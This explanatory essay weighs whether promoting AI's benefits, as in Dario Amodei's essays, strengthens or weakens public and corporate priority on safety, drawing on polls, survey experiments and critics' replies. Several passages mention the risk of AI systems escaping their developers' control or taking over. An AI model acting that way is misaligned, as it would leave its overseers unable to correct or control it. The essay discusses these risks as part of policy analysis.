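# Whether publicizing AI's benefits helps or harms the priority given to safety

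## What counts as publicizing AI's benefits, and what priority for safety means

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), opens with a paragraph saying the technology could bring cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, much faster economic growth, and a world of abundance. Did that paragraph help his case for slowing down?

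Researchers, companies and campaigners disagree about whether telling the public how good advanced AI could be makes people more or less willing to guard against its dangers. The dangers they usually mean are loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and severe economic disruption. Work on preventing loss of control centers on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. An abundance vision is a public description of the large gains advanced AI could bring, such as cured diseases and fast economic growth. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is a detailed example that describes a world in which "everything goes right".

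Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguous terms. People use "positive messaging" for at least four claims, and "taking safety seriously" for at least five things that a citizen, a government or a company might do.

### Four messages that all sound positive

The example sentences below are invented. All four concern the same medical promise.

| Message | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
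| Benefit message | AI could deliver some good thing | "Within ten years, AI could find a cure for Alzheimer's disease." |
| Optimism message | Things will probably go well | "We are going to get AI right, and our children will grow old without Alzheimer's." |
| Efficacy message | A risk can be reduced, and a particular measure would work | "The AI that looks for an Alzheimer's cure could also help someone design a virus, but outside testing before release would catch most of that danger." |
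| Conditional vision | The benefits arrive only if named safety problems are solved | "AI could cure Alzheimer's, but only if researchers first learn to make such powerful systems do what we intend." |

A benefit message describes a good that AI could bring, without forecasting how likely it is. Someone can believe that AI could cure Alzheimer's and also that it will more likely end in catastrophe. An optimism message forecasts that things will go well and need not mention any benefits, as in "we'll be fine." An efficacy message, which claims that a measure would work, is compatible with a very gloomy forecast because the measure might not be adopted. A conditional vision is a benefit message with a condition attached, and it differs more from a plain benefit message when the condition is prominent and specific. For example, "if everything goes right" implies that things can go wrong but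 doesn't specify what has to be fixed.

Real texts mix these kinds of message. Amodei's opening paragraph is mostly a benefit message, though the words "carefully wielded" add a light condition. Later he argues that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, which is an efficacy message. If readers finished the essay more willing to slow AI down, that alone wouldn't show which part had persuaded them.

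### The parts of "priority for safety"

Priority for safety means how much attention and money people will give, and how much regulation and delay they will accept, to reduce AI's dangers. No single poll question measures all four.

Measures of perceived risk, or how dangerous people think AI is, depend on how the question is asked. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of what the public wants from AI regulation, asked respondents to place AI on a single seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". A person who expects AI both to cure cancer and to endanger everyone can only answer in the middle. A message about benefits that impressed her would move her answer toward "opportunity" even if she still thought AI just as dangerous. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, avoided this problem by asking four questions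 about benefits and four separate ones about risks. However, its risk questions range from lost jobs and voter manipulation to threats to humanity's existence, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean fear of catastrophe.

Then there is AI's place among everything else that worries people. Gallup (2026) asks Americans by telephone to name the most important problem facing the country, and offers no list to choose from. In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, 1% gave an answer that fell under advancing computers and technology. Thirty percent named the government or poor leadership, and 13% the cost of living. Yet in a poll from the same month, which Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes for the AP-NORC research center, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and about eight in ten wanted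 the government to make human control of AI a priority. The two results don't conflict. AP-NORC brought up AI and asked for an opinion; Gallup waited for people to bring it up themselves. (Gallup's categories may also hide some of the concern, since a person afraid of losing work to AI might simply say "jobs".)

Support for safety rules is a separate question, and so is acceptance of delay, because a person can favor a rule until it means giving something up. Some pollsters therefore include the tradeoff in the question. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall, Gallup, 2025) reported that 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a February 2026 poll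 of 1,741 registered voters, the tradeoff was the possible loss of America's lead in AI, and voters still chose the rules. These questions are useful, but "more slowly" could mean a month or a decade. The Gallup question also combines safety with data security, so someone worried only about identity theft and someone worried about losing control of AI would give the same answer.

The last part of priority for safety is the money and staff it gets inside the companies. Evidence of this has to come from budgets, headcounts, computing time and commitments such as Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access, rather than from opinion polls. A small number of executives, investors and researchers make these decisions, and a message about AI's benefits could affect them quite differently from how it affects voters.

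One message can raise some of these parts and lower others. If the family of an Alzheimer's patient hears that a cure will come once alignment is solved, they may want far more money for alignment research and, for the same reason, strongly oppose a pause. Voters who hear that outside testing catches dangerous models may think AI is safer and also see more value in a testing law. A frightening message could raise perceived risk while convincing people that no rule will help. So the claim that benefit messages "reduce concern" is incomplete unless the person making it says which concern they measured and how.

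Polls show that some people who are hopeful about AI also want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026. Of those who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43% said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 83% of those who expected very negative effects, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. The survey can't establish that optimism makes people care less about rules. People who distrust regulation in general may also be the people who like new technology, in which case messages about AI didn't produce the gap.

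### How a survey experiment works

To measure a message's effect, researchers have to control who sees it. In a survey experiment, they show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' answers. Random assignment makes large groups alike on average in age, politics, temperament and every other trait, including those nobody measured, so a difference in their answers must come from the message or from chance.

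*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters when writers describe AI in human terms, as something that "thinks" or "decides". Americans recruited online answered questions about AI, read a randomly assigned packet of seven or eight pages, took a comprehension test, and then answered questions about AI again. Some packets used human terms. Others carried the same content in plainer language, and their readers served as the control group, showing how people answered without the human terms. Among the 815 people in the final sample, the human terms made little or no difference to almost anything the study measured.

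Another 97 of those people each read an article warning of catastrophe from AI, and some of their answers did change. They rated AI's effect on society less favorably and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Their views on whether developers bear responsibility for harm barely changed, and the result for fear of losing control of AI was inconclusive.

Hou and colleagues measure the evidence for those shifts with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and about 37 for confidence in testing. But for the warning, they compared readers with their own earlier answers and not with a control group, so some of the change could come from reading about AI and answering questions twice. The testing result deserves extra caution because the questions on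 that topic differed before and after the reading, and everyone received them in the same order.

An effect size measures how large a change is, not how sure researchers are that it happened. Researchers usually calculate it by subtracting the control group's average answer from the message group's and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) had some people read a Fox News article against legalizing marijuana and others an article about grocery shopping. The Fox readers were on average 0.13 standard deviations more conservative on marijuana policy. If answers follow a bell curve, the average Fox reader was more conservative than about 55% of the grocery readers, compared with 50% if the article had no effect. The margin of error ran from just below zero to 0.27.

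Effects of that size are ordinary. In a review of persuasion research, the Sentience Institute notes that meta-analyses of attitude change tend to find small or very small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations with the usual statistical test, researchers need roughly 1,600 people in each group. An experiment with 200 people per group that finds no statistically significant effect can therefore rule out a large effect, but it provides little evidence about a small one.

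Preregistration guards against a different error, selective reporting. Before collecting data, researchers publicly record what they expect, which answers they will compare and how they will analyze them. Without that record, they can measure many outcomes and report only one that changed. Hou and colleagues had thirteen outcomes. If thirteen independent tests each carry a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 49%.

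### What these experiments miss

Most survey experiments expose people to a message once, briefly. In a typical study, according to Coppock's *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (2017), researchers collect background information, deliver the message and record the answers within a few minutes. Participants have agreed to pay attention, and usually nobody argues back. *Survey Experiments and the External Validity of Treatments* reviews the complaint that such messages are unrealistically powerful, since citizens normally hear competing ones. Experiments can also understate effects, because a documentary, a long conversation or years of news coverage may do more than a page of text, as the Sentience Institute points out.

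Experimenters also mostly record what people say, and backing a safety rule in a questionnaire requires no sacrifice, unlike voting, donating or changing careers. Coppock adds that a message may change a person's underlying attitude or only make one answer more likely for the moment, and researchers cannot distinguish the two with a questionnaire given immediately afterward. He expects the effects of messages that merely bring a consideration to mind to fade quickly, and the effects of messages that give people new ideas or information to last longer. If he is right, the effect of a message about AI's benefits might fade quickly among people who have already heard about AI and cancer many times.

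The evidence on whether persuasion fades is mixed. One study discussed in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* found that a message raised support for a bill by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 points ten days later. Only about half the participants came back, too few to show whether the effect had shrunk or whether any of it remained. In Baum and colleagues' marijuana experiment, the Fox effect was about the same size a week later. Repetition seems to make persuasion last longer, at least for a while. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a panel study of 2,588 people and messages about climate change, three messages persuaded no more people than one, but durability after a week was 83%, compared with 32% for a single message. By eight weeks the advantage had gone, and only 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded. Public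 talk about AI goes on for years, which no experiment of this kind comes close to reproducing. Baum and colleagues concluded that even measuring how two exposures add up would take an impractically large sample.

Research on positive futures also has gaps. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which personalized, AI-assisted what-if stories made distant policy risks feel closer to participants. The researchers leave positive futures and attitudes over time to later studies.

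### Where the positions divide

Some AI developers and safety advocates hold that describing a future of abundance gives people a reason to make AI safe and shows what they would lose by failing. Critics reply that this promotes the reward while assuming the hard part is solved, and that it makes the public and governments treat the danger as less urgent. Others think the warnings are what cause harm, and still others regard both promises and warnings as marketing. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether people who hear about AI's benefits come to see it as less dangerous, whether they then also want fewer rules, whether hope leads people to act or lets them relax, and which of these accounts fits what the public and governments have done since 2023.

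## The case that a vision of the benefits strengthens safety

Amodei opened *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, by explaining why he had talked in public far more about AI's dangers than about its benefits, and why he was describing the benefits anyway.

People who heard him discuss the risks often took him for a pessimist. He answers that he focuses on the risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. On this view, safety work is part of getting the benefits, so anyone who wants AI to cure diseases has a reason to care about the risks. He also thinks most people underestimate both how good and how bad AI could be.

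The future he describes depends on what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies. The five to ten years he allows for curing most diseases begin when such a system arrives, and he thinks billions of people could escape poverty in the same period. In biology, he believes that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drive much of the progress, and that powerful AI could raise the rate of such discoveries to at least ten times the present rate by supplying many more talented researchers.

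### Amodei's reasons for silence and for speaking

Amodei gives four reasons for usually saying little about AI's benefits. First, he expects market forces to deliver the technology and many of its benefits whatever he says, unless the risks derail everything. He has more leverage over the risks because their size depends much more on what people do. Second, he worries that the head of an AI company who praises AI may seem to be advertising it or distracting people from its downsides. Third, he dislikes grandiosity. He says some AI leaders and some prominent people in AI risk talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own. Fourth, he wants to avoid science-fiction "baggage". The few people who discuss radical AI futures often dwell on uploaded minds and space travel, which he thinks puts most people off and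 makes the claims seem unreal, even where the technology is possible.

None of these reasons is that an audience might relax, which is the critics' worry. Three of them concern how the speaker comes across, and a more careful writer could partly address those. Leverage is harder to address, because if most of the benefits will arrive anyway, describing them does little good unless it changes what people do about the risks.

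Amodei believes a vision of AI's benefits can strengthen safety. "Fear is one kind of motivator, but it's not enough," he writes. He argues that people also need an outcome to fight for, one that leaves everyone better off and might lead them to set aside their quarrels. At the end of the essay, he says he doesn't know whether such a world is realistic, and that reaching it would take enormous effort from many people.

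Amodei returned to the point in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He recalls wanting to give people "something inspiring to fight for", and finds it odd that both accelerationists, who want faster AI development, and safety advocates had failed to do so. But he devotes this second essay to the dangers and hopes it will "jolt people awake", so he wants the hopeful vision to accompany the warnings. He also observes that in 2025 and 2026 the opportunity in AI, not the risk, was driving many political decisions. He attributes this shift partly to a backlash against sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024, though critics of abundance visions explain it differently.

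Amodei's worry about propaganda has become more pressing since 2024. ITPro's *I think most people are underestimating how bad the risks could be* noted at the time that the first essay came out while Anthropic was looking for funding. In November 2026 he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. He made the prediction in a roadshow video, a pitch to investors before a company first sells shares to the public, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026).

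In the same video Amodei also linked the prediction to safety, saying that the company that gets the risks right would be the one that society trusts to build the benefits. If so, safety is a commercial asset, and the greater the benefits, the more that trust is worth. The blogger Manton Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, called this the most compelling justification for Anthropic's approach that he had seen, but he doubted that it would work because too much gloom might lead people to distrust every AI company. The public would also have to be able to tell which company had got the risks right, and a careless company that had been lucky so far might look just as trustworthy.

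### Existential hope

The idea is older than Anthropic, and many of the people who hold it don't sell AI. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) reached it in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* while trying to define catastrophe. Human extinction is the obvious example, but a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow would also ruin the future, even while people were still alive. That ruin wouldn't be strictly permanent if there were still a slight chance of escape.

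They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. If humanity has a 50% chance of an excellent future and otherwise gets nothing of value, a regime that cuts that chance to 5% destroys nine-tenths of the expected value, even though humanity could still escape it.

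Reversing the definition gives an existential eucatastrophe, an event after which expected value is much higher than before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the origin of life as a probable example of an existential eucatastrophe, and they call the chance of such an event existential hope. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves also treats existential eucatastrophe as the natural inverse of existential catastrophe, and discusses how useful the concept would be in practice.

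One use of a hopeful vision is to show that people can hope for the same thing that safety work aims at. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that getting past an obstacle that would probably have stopped us is a eucatastrophe, because our prospects are much better afterward. So for someone who thinks researchers will probably fail at alignment, solving it would be a eucatastrophe even before AI had cured any diseases.

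Two nonprofits have turned the idea into programs. One is the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against unsafe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but says that reducing large-scale risks is only half its mission. In January 2022 it announced a contest for plausible and appealing visions of 2045, and explained why in *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*. Since then it has backed a screenwriting competition, a podcast and a course. Its *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* describes hopeful stories as "compass and catalyst". *Tomorrow's AI*, one of its 2025 projects, has thirteen scenarios, some good and some bad.

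The Foresight Institute, which has supported work on emerging technologies since 1986, runs a program called Existential Hope that began with a website. Doug Moore (2018) introduced the site as a way to make good futures more likely by asking people to imagine them clearly. In a 2022 forum post, *What would you say gives you a feeling of existential hope*, a member of the team redesigning the site wrote of mapping both "peril and promise". The program now has a podcast and a newsletter, and in May 2026 it offered $10,000 in a contest to map AI futures worth building.

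Amodei found little to fight for, even though the idea has been around this long. *Positive visions for AI*, an essay by Rudolf and Florence on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests three reasons for this in the safety field. People who thought extinction was imminent concentrated on preventing it. People in policy avoided talking about radical benefits because it made them look strange. As AI improved, researchers turned from grand visions to concrete technical problems.

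These groups agree that people should hear more about good futures, but they expect this to have different effects. Some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

### Motivation and recruitment

The motivational argument is that people act when they think a good outcome is possible and depends partly on them. Someone who believes catastrophe is inevitable, or who is sure that everything will be fine, has no reason to study alignment or vote on AI policy. Existential Hope's *What if the future could actually be good?* tells readers that great outcomes are possible but not certain, and that what they choose to study or work on makes a real difference. Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling.

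Such a message is more demanding than an optimistic one because it leaves the outcome open, but it can still be vague about what people should do. "Act ambitiously" could mean testing AI systems more carefully or building them faster. A conditional vision that names alignment as the unsolved problem gives much clearer direction. Whether hope then moves people to act or lets them relax has to be tested in psychological experiments.

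The Future of Life Institute makes a different argument, about public messages. It worries that vivid pictures of disaster make people respond to the mere possibility of a bad outcome and ignore its probability, so that they oppose a technology altogether. The usual remedy is to add that solutions exist. The Institute thinks this is not enough, because it gives people no good reason to tolerate any risk, whereas a picture of the benefits would.

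That is an argument for making people more willing to accept some risk. Doing so could still help safety if it led them to support testing rules that a government might pass, when they might otherwise demand a ban that no government will. But anyone who thinks a ban is the right policy should count that change as a loss.

Recruitment is a narrower goal than moving the public, and perhaps an easier one, since a field can gain a lot from a few hundred capable people. In its newsletter, the Foresight Institute promises to help a new generation of "doers" find their place. The Future of Life Institute said that one aim of its worldbuilding contest was to find collaborators outside its own network, particularly creative people. The contest drew 352 individuals in 144 teams from 44 countries, according to its *Worldbuilding competition* page.

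These numbers show interest, but not how many entrants went on to work on safety. Some already worked on it. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) announced that a joint team from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and another research center had won second prize. Recruits may also go into other fields. The Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* describes a fellowship that supports seven early-career scientists and entrepreneurs a year under this heading. Its stated purpose is to help them advance technological progress, which may or may not include making AI safe.

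Warnings can misfire in the same way. Rudolf and Florence mention that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, with getting him interested in AI. They take this as a reason not to talk only about catastrophe, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt that people who make AI seem important can control how their audience responds.

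### Knowing what to steer towards

Visions of AI's benefits could also help the people who write policy, even if the public never reads them. The Future of Life Institute argues that we need to know where we want a technology to go in order to steer it, and that most public depictions show only outcomes we want to avoid.

The Institute's contest required entrants to describe a 2045 in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can, had existed for at least five years without a major war or other global catastrophe. Entrants had to supply a timeline from 2022 and explain how their world had kept AGI under control and avoided an arms race. The Institute hoped some answers would suggest real policies, as several of its policy initiatives had come out of a worldbuilding event in 2019. The 2019 result is more direct evidence than most of the case has,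 although it is reported by the organizers and doesn't show that those policies were good.

Commenters on the announcement raised the serious objection that a good ending is easier to write if the author assumes that alignment turns out to be simple or that AI improves slowly. One commenter imagined asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID. The commenter argued that these people would have invented a less infectious virus and better masks, and that a government planning from their stories might have ordered lockdowns that did damage but were too weak to stop the disease. The commenter advised starting from a realistic future and then describing actions that would improve it, however hard. One finalist later conceded that they had played partly "on easy mode".

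Contest entrants had to write two short stories of at least 750 words each and explain in fewer than 250 words how AGI had stayed safe. The organizers asked about the hard part, which many visions of abundance skip, but they left little space for the answer.

*AI Pathways*, a pair of detailed scenarios published by the Foresight Institute in August 2025, focuses on the choice of which technology to build. One scenario describes "Tool AI", powerful and controllable systems with little ability to act on their own. The other describes a decentralized approach that favors defensive technologies. The Institute wanted to show alternatives to the usual story of a rush to AGI, and it arranged forecasting questions about milestones in each scenario so that readers could challenge them. One of the organizers said that people seemed to like Tool AI mostly as an interim solution that would give society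 time to prepare while leaving it free to build AGI later.

A vision like that affects safety policy more directly than a list of cured diseases does. If controllable tools could deliver many of the cures, a legislator no longer has to choose between the cures and caution.

### Cooperation through shared gains

Amodei says people need a "positive-sum outcome", where everyone can gain at once. Rival countries have a reason to cut corners if they see AI as a contest with one winner, but they may be more willing to agree on limits if they see that there is plenty for all. Amodei adds that some of the gains appeal to nearly everyone. Few people would argue against saving children from a preventable disease, and he thinks that agreement could easily extend to working together to save everyone's children.

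Rudolf and Florence also describe how AI itself might reduce conflict, for instance by having agents search for a compromise that suits both sides of a land dispute. But this benefit requires advanced AI, and an agreement about how to build it safely has to come earlier, before the gains have arrived.

At that stage a bigger prize can make cooperation harder. Suppose two countries would each receive half the gains if both kept to an agreement, and either could get four-fifths by secretly breaking it. Cheating is then worth an extra three-tenths of the gains. If the gains double, so does the reward for cheating, and a fixed penalty that used to deter it may no longer be enough. The argument for cooperation is stronger if half of an enormous gain is already all a country could want, because the extra three-tenths is then worth little. It also depends on countries trusting that the winner would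 share. In September 2026 Amodei cited the fear that the winner would not share as a reason for building AI at all, arguing that holding back might leave it to authoritarian powers.

### What a bigger prize changes

The last and simplest argument is that the better the future could be, the more we lose by failing, so the more we should do to avoid failure. This argument works for some kinds of safety measure but not others, as a small model with illustrative numbers shows.

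If success is worth *V*, failure is worth 0, and the risk of failure is *r*, then going ahead has an expected value of (1 − *r*)*V*. Suppose a testing program costs a fixed 5 units and lowers the risk by one percentage point. If success is worth 100 units, the program adds 1 unit of expected value, which is less than it costs. If success is worth 1,000, it adds 10 and is well worth paying for. So for safety work that costs only money, the argument is right that we should spend more when the prize is bigger.

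Delay has a different kind of cost. Suppose waiting a year lowers the risk by *d* but also loses a share *c* of the value of success, because people go without the benefits for that year. Waiting is better if

(1 − *c*)(1 − *r* + *d*)*V* > (1 − *r*)*V*.

*V* appears on both sides and cancels. With a 10% risk that a year's wait would cut to 8%, the results are:

| Value of success | Share lost by waiting | Expected value of going ahead | Expected value of waiting |
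|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 91.1 |
| 100 | 3% | 90 | 89.2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 911 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 900 | 892 |

Waiting is the better choice if it loses less than about 2.2% of the value at stake. Making the prize ten times bigger doesn't change this threshold, because it increases the losses from failure and from waiting in the same proportion.

People therefore need to know *c* and *d*, and *c* depends on whose benefits they count. Rudolf and Florence point out that over 50 million people a year die against their will, and conclude that medicine should reach its limit as fast as possible. Those deaths amount to roughly 0.6% of everyone alive. Someone who valued only the lives of people now living, and who thought AI could prevent all those deaths, might set *c*, the loss from a year's delay, at 0.6%. Waiting would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a little more than half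 a percentage point. A patient who would die during that year would lose everything by waiting. Someone who also cares about many future generations would put *c* far below 0.6%, since a year is a tiny part of such a long future.

The same calculation applies to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Near the beginning of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, which is a moving reason to hurry. His case for slowing down rests on his efficacy message about alignment work, which is a claim about *d*, and on his remark that progress will "still seem fast", which suggests a small *c*. His opening paragraph about abundance may have made readers trust him more, but it doesn't support his argument for delay.

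The model so far also leaves out what people already have. Suppose the present world is worth 1 and successful AI would add *V* to it. Failure destroys both, whereas waiting loses only a share of *V*. With the same risks as before and a 3% loss from waiting, waiting is slightly better if AI would add 1, at 1.812 against 1.800. If AI would add 5, going ahead is slightly better, at 5.40 against 5.38. When AI would add little, there is no reason to risk what we already have for it. In this version, a larger *V* can change the better choice from waiting to going ahead, but never the reverse.

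Amodei has said that AI is "such a glittering prize" that restraint is very difficult (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

A vision can still strengthen the case for delay in other ways. If it persuades people to fund much more alignment research, each year of waiting reduces risk more, so *d* rises. If it shows that controllable tools could provide many of the cures in the meantime, as in the Foresight Institute's Tool AI scenario, people lose less by waiting for more dangerous systems, so *c* falls.

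## The case that selling the benefits weakens safety

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also thinks that controllable tools could provide most of what people want from AI. For him this is a reason to reject part of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He replied to the essay with *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024, soon after it came out.

He criticizes the essay's plan for world politics. Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies develop powerful AI quickly, keep chips away from its rivals, and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would also offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei calls the military superiority the stick and the benefits the carrot. The plan therefore uses cures and economic growth to persuade countries to join one side of a race.

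"Hopium" is slang for hope that works like a drug, and Tegmark uses it for the hope that whoever wins the race to AGI will be able to control it. He argues that companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to align or control it. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if nobody can control AGI, both sides lose as soon as either one builds it. Tegmark calls this a suicide race. He points out that Amodei agrees that AI smarter than people could take over, but the two disagree about whether its developers will keep control.

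Some illustrative numbers show why the size of the prize matters here. Suppose a country values holding back at 50, winning the race at 100, and losing control of AI at nothing. Racing is worthwhile only if the chance of keeping control is above 50%. If an abundance vision persuades the government that winning is worth 200, it should race at any chance above 25%. Tegmark wants to raise the value of holding back. He thinks AI tools that people can control could transform medicine, prevent road deaths and make goods cheaper, and that AGI would add little to this for now. If such tools made holding back worth 180, racing for a prize of 200 would require a 90% chance of control. (The calculation leaves out the rival country. If it races anyway, holding back is worth less.)

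Tegmark objects to promising benefits from a system that nobody knows how to control, not to benefit messages in general, and his own essay ends with one. He would make the benefits conditional on safety by law, letting companies sell AGI only once they had met numerical safety standards, as the makers of drugs and jet engines must. The profits would then reward companies for solving the control problem.

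Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, objected instead that *Machines of Loving Grace* assumes someone has already solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want. Amodei acknowledges this in a parenthesis: "if we have an unaligned AI, we're back to talking about risks." One commenter thought he had set the problem aside deliberately. Another, who had searched Anthropic's website and Amodei's own for "extinction" and found nothing, called the essay a heavily filtered account of his beliefs, from the head of a company that sells AI. Someone else pointed out that he had discussed existential risk in testimony to Congress and had signed a public statement about it.

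Two years later Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was still making a similar objection. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays is that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential and the idea that all will be well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

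The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big AI companies, is more concerned with the harm AI already does. In 2025 it called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that might solve everything seems to justify any harm done in building it. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from data centers on the grounds that people won't cooperate to stop climate change anyway, so AGI has the best chance of solving it. According to AI Now, people who promised that technology would fix a social problem used to have to show how, but people who promise AGI don't. It makes a similar complaint about warnings of extinction. AI Now also doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. AI's progress since then has weakened that doubt, but the argument about harm doesn't depend on it, because even a promise that comes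 true can distract people from who is being harmed in the meantime.

These critics are making at least four claims about what benefit messages cause:

1. The condition "if it is safe" drops out as people repeat the message.
2. Listeners absorb an unstated premise, that alignment is a problem people can solve.
3. The benefits become a reason to hurry, or to remove rules.
4. The speaker gains licence to build.

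Any of these could be true while the others are false, and each needs its own evidence.

### The condition drops out

A headline has room for "AI could cure most diseases" but not for "provided that researchers first learn to tell when a system is deceiving them." Even if each person who repeats the message has an 80% chance of including the condition, only about a third of the versions still contain it after five retellings.

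People with no wish to promote AI also drop the conditions attached to its benefits. AI Now refers to the scientific discoveries that Amodei "promises", though he presented them as what might happen if everything went right. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes the opening of Amodei's September essay but skips the sentence containing the condition, which begins "Carefully wielded". He keeps the next sentence, which warns how serious the risks are.

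Two examples can't show how often this happens. Researchers could collect speeches and essays that attach an explicit condition to AI's benefits, then count how often the condition is repeated in news reports, social media posts and politicians' remarks. They would have to do the same for warnings, because people shorten those too. "AI could cause a catastrophe if companies rush" easily becomes "AI will kill us all." If promises and warnings lose their qualifications equally often, the problem is with public debate in general, and it is a weak reason to keep quiet about benefits.

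A commenter on LessWrong defended the simplicity of Amodei's message by citing a rule of thumb that only about five words of any message reach a large audience. But if that is right, most people won't hear the condition that alignment must be solved, as the critics say. A better reply is that speakers can choose a message that is short enough and puts the condition first, such as the four-word "Solve alignment, cure cancer."

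Amodei has mostly put his warnings in separate essays. Fifteen months after describing the benefits, he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, the subject of Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (2026). The essay is long enough to answer the complaint that he had written in detail only about the upside, but people who hear only about the cures will still miss the condition attached to them. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought the essay good in many ways but wanted blunter language. Amodei wrote about "autonomy risks" instead of saying that AI might take over, which Mowshowitz thinks makes the danger easier to ignore for anyone who would rather not hear about it.

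### Listeners absorb the premise

People often accept what a speaker takes for granted. If a guest mentions that her sister is parking the car, you conclude that she has a sister, though she wasn't trying to tell you that. A detailed description of AI curing diseases might work the same way. To follow it, readers have to imagine AI that does what people want, and some may go on assuming that this is the AI we'll get.

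The LessWrong readers found another hidden premise, about the speed of AI progress. Amodei describes five to ten years in which AI is somewhat smarter than the best human minds. One commenter thought AI would go far beyond that level if companies developed it as fast as they could, so the future in the essay would require either a massive effort to slow AI down or surprisingly slow progress. The commenter expected the vast majority of readers to miss this.

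An Anthropic employee replied that the essay was, as far as they knew, an honest account of what Amodei believed. The employee also suggested why progress might slow after the first powerful systems. For example, the methods that align those systems might fail on much smarter ones, and researchers might need a long time to find better ones. But the employee agreed that Amodei should have made the conditions of his prediction clearer. If the future he predicted does depend on a deliberate slowdown, he left out what many safety advocates are asking for.

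Researchers could test whether readers absorb the premise about alignment by randomly assigning them to three groups. One group would read a description of AI's benefits that leaves out alignment. Another would read the same description with an added explanation that nobody yet knows how to align very powerful systems. A control group would read about something else. The researchers would then ask everyone how hard it will be to keep advanced AI under control, as well as whether AI is good or bad.

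Even if readers absorb the premise, this does harm only if the premise is false or they become too sure of it. Amodei thinks it's true. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he writes of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He says that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong.

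Those are good reasons to think that people can raise or lower the risk, but they don't show how low it can go. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But he doubts that "operational excellence", his name for doing the job well with moderate caution, will be enough for superintelligence.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, not the extra year or two that Amodei wrote about in September. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Nobody can test either view directly before the systems in question exist, but an audience that hears only about the benefits doesn't learn that there is a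 dispute.

### The benefits become a reason to hurry

In his November essay, Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. So the benefits are part of his case against a pause, though he also offers them as a reason for safety work.

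AI Now argues more broadly that talk of an inevitable race to AGI gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing AI systems affect the public. It says both the Biden and Trump administrations used public investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to push American companies ahead.

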